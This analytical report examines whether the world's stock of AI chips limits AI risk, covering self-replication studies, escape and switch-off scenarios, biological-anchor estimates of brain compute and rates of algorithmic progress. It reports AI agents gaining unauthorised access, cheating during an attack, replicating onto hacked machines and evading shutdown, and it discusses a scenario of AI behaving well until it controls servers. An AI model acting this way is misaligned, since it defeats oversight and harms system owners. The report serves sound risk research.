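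When many copies are running, rare behaviour also happens regularly. Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorised access in a review of 141,006 test runs, or about 21 per million, and later reported a fourth that the review had missed. These runs were hacking exercises, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But at any given rate, ten times as many runs produce about ten times as many incidents, and the number of runs depends on the number of chips.

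### Do more copies make a limited model dangerous?

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that a million copies of a system that can't do something won't be able to do it either. Copies do share the same blind spots. How far the objection holds for attacks depends on whether the model succeeds never or only rarely:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts

If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, but more attempts don't help if the true success rate is zero.

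Tests often can't tell these cases apart. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could break into a computer and leave a working copy of a language model on it. The study comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 attempts in which it didn't refuse. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 85 times in a row 43% of the time.

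Attackers benefit from this arithmetic more than employers do, because an attacker may need only one success and can ignore the failures. But failed attempts can alert the defenders, and attempts by identical copies aren't independent, so the real chance of success is lower than the formula gives.

METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own results but informed the rest. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. The 2024 objection that groups of models add little to a single one was about GPT-4, and it no longer fits the evidence well. Still, about 1,200 agents made these gains, and nobody knows whether 120,000 would have achieved much more or mostly repeated one another's work. METR's records show that the coordinating agent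 was already complaining about duplicated effort.

### Can the owners switch the chips off?

Owners can cut the power to a data centre, and a company will sometimes stop valuable work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back one large run until 28 August.

But nobody switched anything off during the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why so many ended then. OpenAI detected the unusual activity only on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Being able to switch a system off is of limited use if the problem is discovered a week later. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot".

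Karnofsky answers the objection by arguing that AI systems would behave well while people gave them more work and more machines, and act only once they had servers of their own. No existing model is known to have followed such a plan, and the agents in the July attack openly discussed their cheating in messages that investigators could read. The switch therefore looks like good protection against current models inside their developers' data centres, if someone is watching. It offers much less protection against copies on thousands of machines with different owners.

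Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He meant a more capable group than the one in July, so his forecast depends on progress that mostly wouldn't happen if algorithms stopped improving. In November, a series of technical failures hit American companies and the aviation authority. IBTimes UK reports that officials and the companies traced the failures to ordinary faults and found no evidence that AI was involved, as some people had suspected.

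### How much computing power could an attacker or escaped AI obtain?

The total stock matters to an attacker only if they can get hold of some of it. The table shows how many copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters different amounts could run, assuming the previous section's rates and $2 per hour for each H100e. The last column uses that section's worst case, 128,000-token prompts read from scratch.

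| Source | H100e | Share of reference stock | Copies, short prompts | Copies, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million of rental over a year | 57 | 0.0003% | 1,100 | 23 |
| $100 million of rental over a year | 5,700 | 0.03% | 114,000 | 2,300 |
| 1% of OpenAI's chips in December 2025 | 17,400 | 0.09% | 350,000 | 7,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 3% | 13 million | 264,000 |

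The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate. It shows that determined buyers can obtain hundreds of thousands of H100e even when a government forbids the sale, but it does not cover how the owners use the chips.

A criminal with a million dollars could therefore run a small group of agents, but they couldn't be copies of Astra, because OpenAI doesn't let anyone download Astra's weights. Outside estimates cited by AISI put the models that anyone can download four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If algorithms stopped improving everywhere, this gap could shrink, since other developers could still scale up the methods they knew. The danger from misuse could then grow for a while even if the best models didn't improve.

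In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI agents acting on their own acquire resources and evade shutdown. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested parts of this in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights, installing the copy and keeping it running. The models were best at obtaining computing power and could rent machines from cloud providers. They had trouble with identity checks and with staying in place for long periods, and the team concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

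Success rates on AISI's tests of self-replication skills rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though only in simplified, controlled settings. In the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of the attempts it didn't refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

The 81% needs two qualifications. Opus can't reach its own weights, so it was installing Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker open model whose own success rate was 19%. The researchers had also given the target computers a single known kind of weakness, left them otherwise undefended, and told the agent where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs.

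Palisade also published a simulation in which Opus creates 13,000 copies of itself in twelve hours, with the number of copies doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade presents it as an upper limit, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. If each copy needed two H100s, as Qwen does, the copies would fill the entire reference stock after another eight and a half hours of doubling. Since most of those chips are behind the defences of large cloud companies, a real outbreak would run out of targets long before that.

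Size is a further obstacle for the strongest models. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Holding it in memory would take at least eight servers with eight H100s each, while the smaller Qwen models fit on one A100. To escape, the larger model would have to transfer all 5 terabytes unnoticed and find linked machines to run on.

Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, argues that fears of self-replicating AI are rarely grounded in computer science or in the economics of running such a system. The economics can now be roughly checked. Air and colleagues estimate that renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour, or $44,000 to $70,000 a year. An agent that could keep a skilled remote job would easily cover that, especially since two H100s can run many copies at once. An agent without a steady income would soon lose its rented chips.

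Criminals can avoid paying for computing power by stealing it. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack in which criminals ran a malicious agent on their victims' AI systems, at the victims' expense. The criminals mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec doesn't say how many victims there were, so the amount of computing power stolen is unknown.

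An uncontrolled AI system could probably reach more chips at its own developer than anywhere else. One per cent of OpenAI's chips is three times as many as $100 million would rent for a year, and the agents that OpenAI tests already run on its chips. But the developer also has the best chance of noticing an uncontrolled system and the most complete power to stop it.

### Which harms depend on the amount of compute

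The harms that people fear from AI require very different amounts of computing power. The last column of the table is for a stock of 2 million H100e, which is 90% smaller than the reference stock and about the amount that existed in early 2024.

| Harm | Compute needed | Main limit other than chips | With 90% fewer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | minutes on one chip | laboratory skill and materials | almost no change |
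| Persuasion and fraud | about one H100 for past campaigns | reaching people and being believed | almost no change |
| Cyberattack | tens to thousands of H100e | finding flaws before defenders fix them | fewer attacks at once |
| Loss of control | unknown | what models can and tend to do | slower growth, if it happens at all |
| Mass automation | millions of H100e | tasks that models do reliably | far less automation |

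Biological misuse needs the least computing power. An H100 can generate a million tokens of advice, enough to fill several books, in about 17 minutes. Training the model took many more chips, but developers have already done that, and one user with one chip is equally dangerous whether the world has 2 million H100e or 20 million.

Persuasion and fraud also need little computing power. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated how much AI models would need to reproduce real disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, including automated disinformation around the Brexit vote and a business fraud that cost companies millions. Ten V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017, would provide more than the upper estimate for every campaign. Together they do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as one H100, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

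Puri used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that they are good enough for such campaigns. As partial evidence that they are, he cites a 2025 study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. He also found that ordinary work, such as training a recommendation system, takes more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit on chips low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate use of AI.

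Cyberattacks depend more on quantity, because searching more software finds more flaws. But if models stopped improving, they could find only a limited set of flaws in any existing program, and its owners could use the same models to find and repair those flaws. The danger might then be greatest in the first months and decline as the repairs spread. The repairs would do little for systems whose owners rarely install updates, and new software would add new flaws.

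Mass automation is the only harm that clearly requires a huge stock of chips. A company can't replace a million workers without running enough copies of an AI model to do their jobs, and each copy uses a share of a chip. If algorithms don't improve, the stock therefore limits how many copies can work at once.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to assess because different scenarios need very different numbers of chips. Karnofsky's scenario eventually requires tens or hundreds of millions of AI copies, so it couldn't happen in a world with few chips. The small rogue deployments that METR considered plausible in early 2026 would need only a few servers, so a smaller stock of chips would limit their growth but wouldn't prevent them. With today's models, weak robustness would probably stop these deployments before a shortage of chips did. With a model from a training run many times larger than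 any so far, the supply of chips could become the main limit, and that supply is already large.

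## Do the existing chips already match what human brains compute?

By rated speed, the existing chips probably match many human brains. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a single H100 matches two brains, and the reference stock of 20 million H100e matches about 40 million. But the figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the chips compare much less well on memory.

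Comparing chips with brains is part of the oldest argument that hardware no longer limits AI. A brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn a language, prove a theorem and plan a war, so some finite amount of computation must be enough for general intelligence. Once computers exceed that amount, only the right program is missing. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based forecasts on this reasoning, starting in the 1980s.

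### Putting a number on the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He wanted a number of operations per second that would be enough for any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He wasn't looking for the smallest such number, which could be far lower.

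His main method counts the brief electrical pulses (spikes) that neurons send one another across junctions called synapses. A brain has about 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. In the simplest model, each spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Allowing up to 100 operations per spike, to cover learning and the finer behaviour of synapses, raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

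The brain's energy supply seems too small for the 10 or even 100 spikes per second per neuron that many older estimates assumed. According to a 2003 calculation that Carlsmith cites, even 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Another method starts from a program that does the job of one part of the brain, then scales up. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations per second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares, for example, mass, neurons or synapses, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in detail need far more computation, and scaling them up would give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these results less weight because the retina may not represent the rest of the brain and the networks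 may be larger than the job requires.

Physics suggests an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one computer operation can replace each step, then 7 × 10²¹ operations per second are enough to match the brain's computation. Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible but doesn't treat the limit as certain.

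The last method compares how fast brains and computers move data. On one rough estimate, Nvidia's V100 moves data faster than a brain, which would suggest that the brain performs no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ operations per second. A similar comparison with supercomputers gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith had not checked these figures closely and put little weight on them.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers.

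### How many brains the stock would match

The reference stock has a peak speed of about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. Dividing that by Carlsmith's figures gives the following:

| Operations per second for one brain | Brains per H100 | Brains matched by 20 million H100e | Brains matched by 40 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 200 | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 | 40 million | 80 million |
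| 10¹⁷ | 0.02 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 10²¹ | 0.000002 | 40 | 80 |

The last column covers all chips delivered by September 2026. They match roughly the whole human population on the lowest estimate and about 1% of it on the middle one. These figures use peak speeds, so at the 10% utilisation assumed earlier for generating text, each would be a tenth as large.

The uncertainty is enormous, but it hardly affects whether the world has enough arithmetic capacity for one artificial mind. Even if matching one brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough, the installed chips would match dozens of brains.

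### Is a chip's operation worth a spike?

The 8-bit format is a fairly small worry, and deciding which events in the brain to count is a harder problem. Studies that Carlsmith reviews suggest that a synapse's strength carries roughly 5 bits of information or less and a neuron's voltage carries 6 or 7, so he guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but accelerators usually do the multiplication even when one of the numbers is zero. A brain simulation that updated every synapse once per millisecond would take at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the reference stock could run only 40,000 to 400,000 brains. Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple model assumes. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer neural network to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed model neuron. Using such a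 network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ operations per second.

But counting small parts can also produce a number that is far too high. Carlsmith tries the method on a V100 chip as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times per second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times what the chip really does. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can often summarise the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons, so a model might not need to simulate every neuron.

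The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million operations per second for each neuron, simulating them all would take about 300 million operations per second, which a phone could easily handle. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers didn't know enough about how the neurons work, and more accelerators would not have supplied that knowledge.

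Memory changes the comparison most. At one byte per synapse, a brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 H100s. At 80 gigabytes per H100e, the whole reference stock could hold 1,600 to 16,000 different brains, not 40 million. For each brain, reading one byte per arriving spike would also use the full memory bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s.

These limits are looser for copies of a single mind, which could share one set of weights, as copies of a language model do. They would apply in full to different minds, or to copies that kept learning separately and so needed their own weights.

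### Running a mind and creating one

Everything so far concerns running a finished mind, but creating one takes much more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a 2015 image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took a billion times as much to train.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used the work of Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Transformative AI here means AI with enough economic impact to raise world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Nobody had trained such a system, so she started from several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

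The smallest is the computation in one human lifetime. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds (about 32 years). Cotra expected machine learning to need about a thousand times more. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on roughly 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Babies may also inherit some knowledge from evolution, such as a feel for faces or for how objects move.

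Her neural network anchors assume a model that does ten times as many operations per second as a brain and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. They then extrapolate from existing models to find how much experience it would need:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra calls the seconds per data point the horizon, meaning how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. They can tell at once if the task is predicting the next word, but it might take years if the task is running a company. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 30 trillion data points, the formula gives 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra's medium horizon is about 9 hours, and her long one is about a year.

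The genome anchor also has a long horizon but a parameter count of only about 750 million, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra supposes that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations per second, as many as a tiny worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

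The table shows how long the reference stock, running at 30% utilisation, would take to perform the computation in each of her median estimates. The stock performs 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in one year.

| Anchor | FLOP | Cotra's probability | Time on 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, raw | 10²⁴ | – | 84 seconds |
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 days |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 27 years |
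| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 8,000 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 80,000 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 270 million years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 270 billion years |

The remaining 10% is the probability that even evolution's total would be too little. The adjusted lifetime figure is ten times her initial median of 10²⁷ because she ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used and gave less probability to amounts they could easily have afforded. The chips delivered by September 2026 would halve all the times.

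By these medians, running the whole stock for a year would provide enough computation only for the hypothesis that Cotra considered least likely. But the distribution around each median spans many powers of ten, and her figures assume the methods of 2020. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, the short-horizon run would now take about two weeks, and the medium-horizon run would still take more than a century.

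### Training runs have already passed a human lifetime

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times the raw lifetime figure, and training Grok 4 used about 500 times. Informal estimates for the largest models of 2026 are a little over 1,000 times, roughly Cotra's initial median for that anchor. If only the number of operations mattered, AI with an adult's full range of abilities should have appeared by 2023.

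Today's models beat most people at many tasks, but they learned from far more text than anyone could read, and world economic growth is nowhere near 30%. One explanation is that their training methods use computation less efficiently than a child's brain does. Another is that the child has a head start from evolution, which the lifetime figure leaves out. The estimate for the brain may also be too low. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, a lifetime would be 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training would have used only five lifetimes' worth. We can't tell from the training runs which of these explanations hold.

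Cotra argued in 2020 that if a training run of 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for one already. Developers have since paid for runs across that whole range, which provide a better test of the lifetime hypothesis than she had. The results are evidence against the versions of the hypothesis that require the least compute, at least for the methods developers tried, although the economic effects of the newest models may not have had time to appear.

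By contrast, the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ is probably much too high. By Cotra's count, all of Grok 4's training equals less than a minute of evolution, yet Grok 4 can write sentences, an ability that evolution took far longer to produce. Gradual training by adjusting weights is evidently far more efficient than natural selection.

### Could one chip be enough?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, takes the low estimates seriously. In January 2023 he put a 75% probability on one high-end gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 being able to run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming somebody had already discovered the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient. He argues that a computer could carry out the brain's method of learning directly, in whatever way suits the chip, without needing to imitate neurons.

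Suppose an algorithm learned as efficiently as a person does, and a lifetime of human brain computation takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s could train it in about 20 days at 30% utilisation, which would cost a little under $1 million at $2 per chip per hour. Thousands of organisations could afford the chips, so the size of the world's stock would not affect whether someone could build such a mind, only how many copies could run afterwards.

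The main technical objection is memory. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, while a brain's synapses hold at least 100 terabytes at one byte each, so Byrnes is right only if the useful contents of a mind fit into about 1/4,000 of that space. That much compression may be possible, since language models small enough for such a card can already answer questions on more subjects than any one person, and much of what synapses store may be redundant. But those models are much less capable than the largest ones, so they don't prove that a whole mind would fit.

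The larger objection is that nobody knows the algorithm. The genome suggests that it could be compact, since 750 megabytes contain the plan for the whole body, including the brain. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that plan, and knowing how short a program is doesn't help much in writing it. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so economical, reasoning that if they could, they would already be using similar designs to save money on training.

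### Yudkowsky's criticism of biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, criticized the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A designer could succeed with far less computation than a brain uses, or fail with far more, depending on how well they understand intelligence. He also expected human-level AI to come from methods unknown in 2020, to which Cotra's extrapolations wouldn't apply. He cited the approach's poor record as well, noting that Moravec had used the same kind of reasoning in 1988 to forecast human-level AI for around 2010.

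According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's framework assumes that computing power is a key bottleneck for AI. If the bottleneck is ideas instead, a better estimate of how much the brain computes doesn't improve the forecast.

Karnofsky defends the method more narrowly in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the report useful for setting limits. He argues that if even a wasteful route to human-level AI will become affordable by some date, it is hard to be confident that such AI will arrive much later. Scott Alexander's review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (2022), leaves the matter open in its subtitle, "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

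Karnofsky's defence is reasonable, but the upper and lower limits are both loose. The evolution anchor, the natural candidate for an upper limit, counts the computation in animals' brains but omits the world they lived in. Repeating evolution on computers would require simulating an environment too, which might take a great deal of computation. Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, people would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet however unlikely that was. At the lower end, Byrnes's argument allows for human-level AI on consumer hardware sold years ago.

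The comparison with brains supports the claim that human-level AI is possible in principle on existing chips, but it doesn't show when such AI might be built. In 2020, Carlsmith observed that a V100 costing about $10,000 and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, already covered the estimates he found most plausible, and he warned that this didn't mean such AI would arrive soon. Matching a brain's speed also doesn't make a chip dangerous, since the risk still depends on the software it runs.

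## If no more chips were added, how far could better algorithms raise the risk?

If no chips were added but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after three years the reference stock of 20 million H100e could do as much as 540 million running today's algorithms. That pace would be hard to sustain, because past gains depended partly on larger and larger training runs and on more computing power for experiments. A simple model that assumes constant research effort gives a three-year gain of 4 to 7 times instead of 27. AI systems that do research could raise that figure, though researchers disagree about whether a chip shortage would limit those systems.

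### What effective compute means

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Take a model that costs 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer could train an equally good model for a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. For a constant stock,

effective compute = physical compute × (yearly gain)^years

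At three times a year, the stock is worth 9 times as much after two years and 27 times after three.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the rate at about sixfold, with an interval of 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gave 16 to 60 for a related quantity. The table applies each rate to the reference stock.

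| Yearly gain | Estimate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 60 million | 180 million | 540 million |
| 6 | Epoch AI | 120 million | 720 million | 4.3 billion |
| 16 | MIRI, low | 320 million | 5.1 billion | 82 billion |
| 60 | MIRI, high | 1.2 billion | 72 billion | 4.3 trillion |

Every entry doubles for the 40 million H100e delivered by September 2026. Across Epoch AI's interval, the three-year figure could be anywhere from 20 million, which means no gain, to 2.5 trillion. Broken chips matter little by comparison, since about three-quarters of the stock would still work after three years.

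These figures are about training efficiency, which grows faster than the number of copies the chips can run. Suppose a developer can train an equally good model with a ninth of the compute, and the saving comes equally from a smaller model and less training text, as the Chinchilla rule implies. The model then has a third as many parameters, so the same chips can run three times as many copies.

### Why the estimates differ

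Ho and colleagues measured how the compute that language models needed for a given level of performance fell from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. MIRI's study covers 2023 to 2025 and includes everything done to a model after pretraining.

MIRI also measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after one developer has reached it. It used scores from an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, MIRI picked the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, then fitted a line through their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls 57-fold.

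Some of these lines are based on only a few models released close together. The line for a score of 45 implies a 30,000-fold gain per year, based on six models released within seven months. The line for a score of 50 implies only a doubling, based on two models released five weeks apart, and the study gives it no weight. MIRI's author expects a 20-fold gain over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

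In the discussion under the full post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author removed them, the average fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still argued that newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference, where the study doesn't count it. Still, the critic's own forecast for one capability level was a 13-fold saving in a year, so both sides expected catch-up to be much faster than threefold a year.

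Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), and the study doesn't count the large model's training as part of the small one's. Rivals also know that the goal is achievable. A 60-fold catch-up rate therefore doesn't mean the leading developer gets 60 times as much out of its own chips each year, and the table's 4.3 trillion is not a sensible forecast of what the stock could do.

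The rates of three and six are more relevant to the frontier, but even these are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

### Do the gains depend on larger training runs?

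All these rates come from years in which training runs grew much larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated how much of the progress depended on that growth. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Most of the individual improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than half.

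They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training run for a notable model of 2023, the advantage is 352 times.

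The other large gain, a factor of 3.7 at the same scale, came from the Chinchilla rule, which replaced a less efficient way of dividing compute between parameters and text. All the remaining improvements were worth a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain, including the transformer's, was about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues find a total gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other people's estimates for improvements they didn't test.

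Much of what looks like steady yearly progress may therefore come from two inventions whose benefits increase as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger modern transformers. The transformers' efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer of the same size.

The 352 figure is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in how LSTMs scale would change the result a lot. The total also falls short of the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues found for the same period, so better data or other improvements may account for a further factor of 6.5. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that some advances are valuable only at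 large scale, and estimates the transformer's gain at that scale at 10 to 50 times.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a deliberately extreme example of what this could mean for a fixed stock. Suppose that

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

With compute at 10, raising algorithms from 4 to 10 lifts capability from 40 to 100. Raising algorithms to 1,000 adds nothing further, because there isn't enough compute to use them. But the paper also notes that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If chips stopped arriving, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work with a fixed amount of compute.

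Developers could also do much larger training runs with a fixed stock of chips by moving chips from other work. Algorithmic improvements that depend on scale could therefore continue to produce gains for several years after the last chip was added.

### How much computing power does an invention take?

Algorithmic improvements may help only in large training runs, even if researchers can discover them on a few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how much computation the experiments reported in the original paper used and how fast the hardware was.

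The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight of Nvidia's 2016 chips. One H100 could do that work in a little over a day. A quarter of the 36 innovations used almost no computation because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100s.

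The computation required is rising, though. It grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, the reference stock could still perform about 370,000 experiments of that size in a year. At the same growth rate, that number would fall below 1,000 in about 2034.

Barnett counts only published successes, not the failed attempts before them or the later tests at full scale, so real research needs considerably more compute. But researchers short of chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. For many years, a fixed stock of chips is unlikely to stop people from having and testing new ideas, but it could make it hard to find out which ideas work in the largest models.

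### What happens when compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect computing power directly to what AI systems can do. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's computing power for research and training also grew exponentially. In their model, algorithms improve according to

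yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the computing power used for experiments. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the experiments less than doubles the progress. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the model makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

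A partial test compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose with training compute roughly as a power law, and a single slope fitted both families well. Doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. The benefit showed signs of levelling off for the largest models, but it is hard to be sure from only two families.

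With OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply slower growth from about 2028, the model projects that systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer.

This forecast is for a slowdown, not a complete stop, and it assumes that computing power for experiments, rather than labour, limits research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. AISI's shorter doubling time for hacking tasks suggests that the assumption of steady growth has weakened since 2025.

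The same equation also gives an estimate for the fixed-chip case. If *E* stays constant and algorithms start out improving threefold a year,

gain after t years = (1 + 1.1 × β × t)^(1/β)

where 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3. An estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite makes β and λ nearly equal. If both are 1, algorithms improve 4.3 times over three years. If both are 0.5, they improve 7 times. The 27-fold gain requires research to speed up just enough each year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which in the past meant more researchers and more chips.

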